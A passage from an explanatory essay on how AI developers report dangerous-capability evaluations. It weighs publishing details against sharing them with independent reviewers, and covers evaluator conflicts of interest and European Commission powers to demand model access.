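The loss of outside checking can be serious. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients were exposed to a higher risk of heart problems. Merck did this deliberately, and nothing suggests that AI developers are doing the same. But secrecy also makes honest mistakes harder to find. The virology result for o3 misled readers even though OpenAI had hidden nothing about the format. If OpenAI had withheld the format, outsiders would have found it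 much harder to work out why SecureBio's scores were different.

### What a trusted reviewer can replace

Under STREAM, a developer that leaves out sensitive details can still get credit by giving them to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the report that it has checked them. That party can read the dangerous questions, look at the prompts and tools, and judge whether the published summary matches the full evidence. If it has access to the model, it can also rerun the test.

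Suppose a reviewer with full access has a 60% chance of noticing a particular flaw, and an expert who reads only the public report has a 20% chance. If ten such experts read the report independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one notices the flaw. But if the flaw is in a redacted passage, the experts cannot find it, while the reviewer still has a 60% chance.

Showing the material to a reviewer is therefore better than showing it to nobody outside the company, but worse than publishing it when that is safe. Ten readers also bring different expertise. A virologist may notice that the questions are unrealistic, and a statistician may notice that the confidence interval is too narrow. Reed and colleagues similarly argue for sharing details with more reviewers, especially since developers sometimes test their models under severe time pressure.

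Even a reviewer who sees every prompt and transcript has the same difficulty as the developer in generalizing from the results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the settings in which evaluators tested the model.

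An evaluator's dependence on the company it assesses is another limit. In September 2026 the heads of six companies signed a document at the White House pledging, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, and NPR reports that without uniform rules, evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. A reviewer that needs the company's permission for its next review has a reason to be lenient. Even a reviewer that isn't lenient may be unable to share its reasons, as when Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

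A public authority can be in a stronger position than a reviewer hired by the developer. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request information from providers of general-purpose models, demand access to a model and order a recall. It doesn't need an invitation, although it still needs enough skilled staff to use what it receives. It can also decide how much risk the public should bear, a question on which a hired reviewer has no special authority.

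A reviewer's statement also needs to describe how the review was done. "We examined the elicitation and found it adequate" could mean that two people read a summary in an afternoon, or that a team spent six weeks trying to get a higher score. The reviewer can state which model and documents it saw, whether it reran any tests, what the company withheld, who paid for the work, and whether the company could veto or edit the statement. These details wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or copy a model, so there is little reason to leave them out of the public report.
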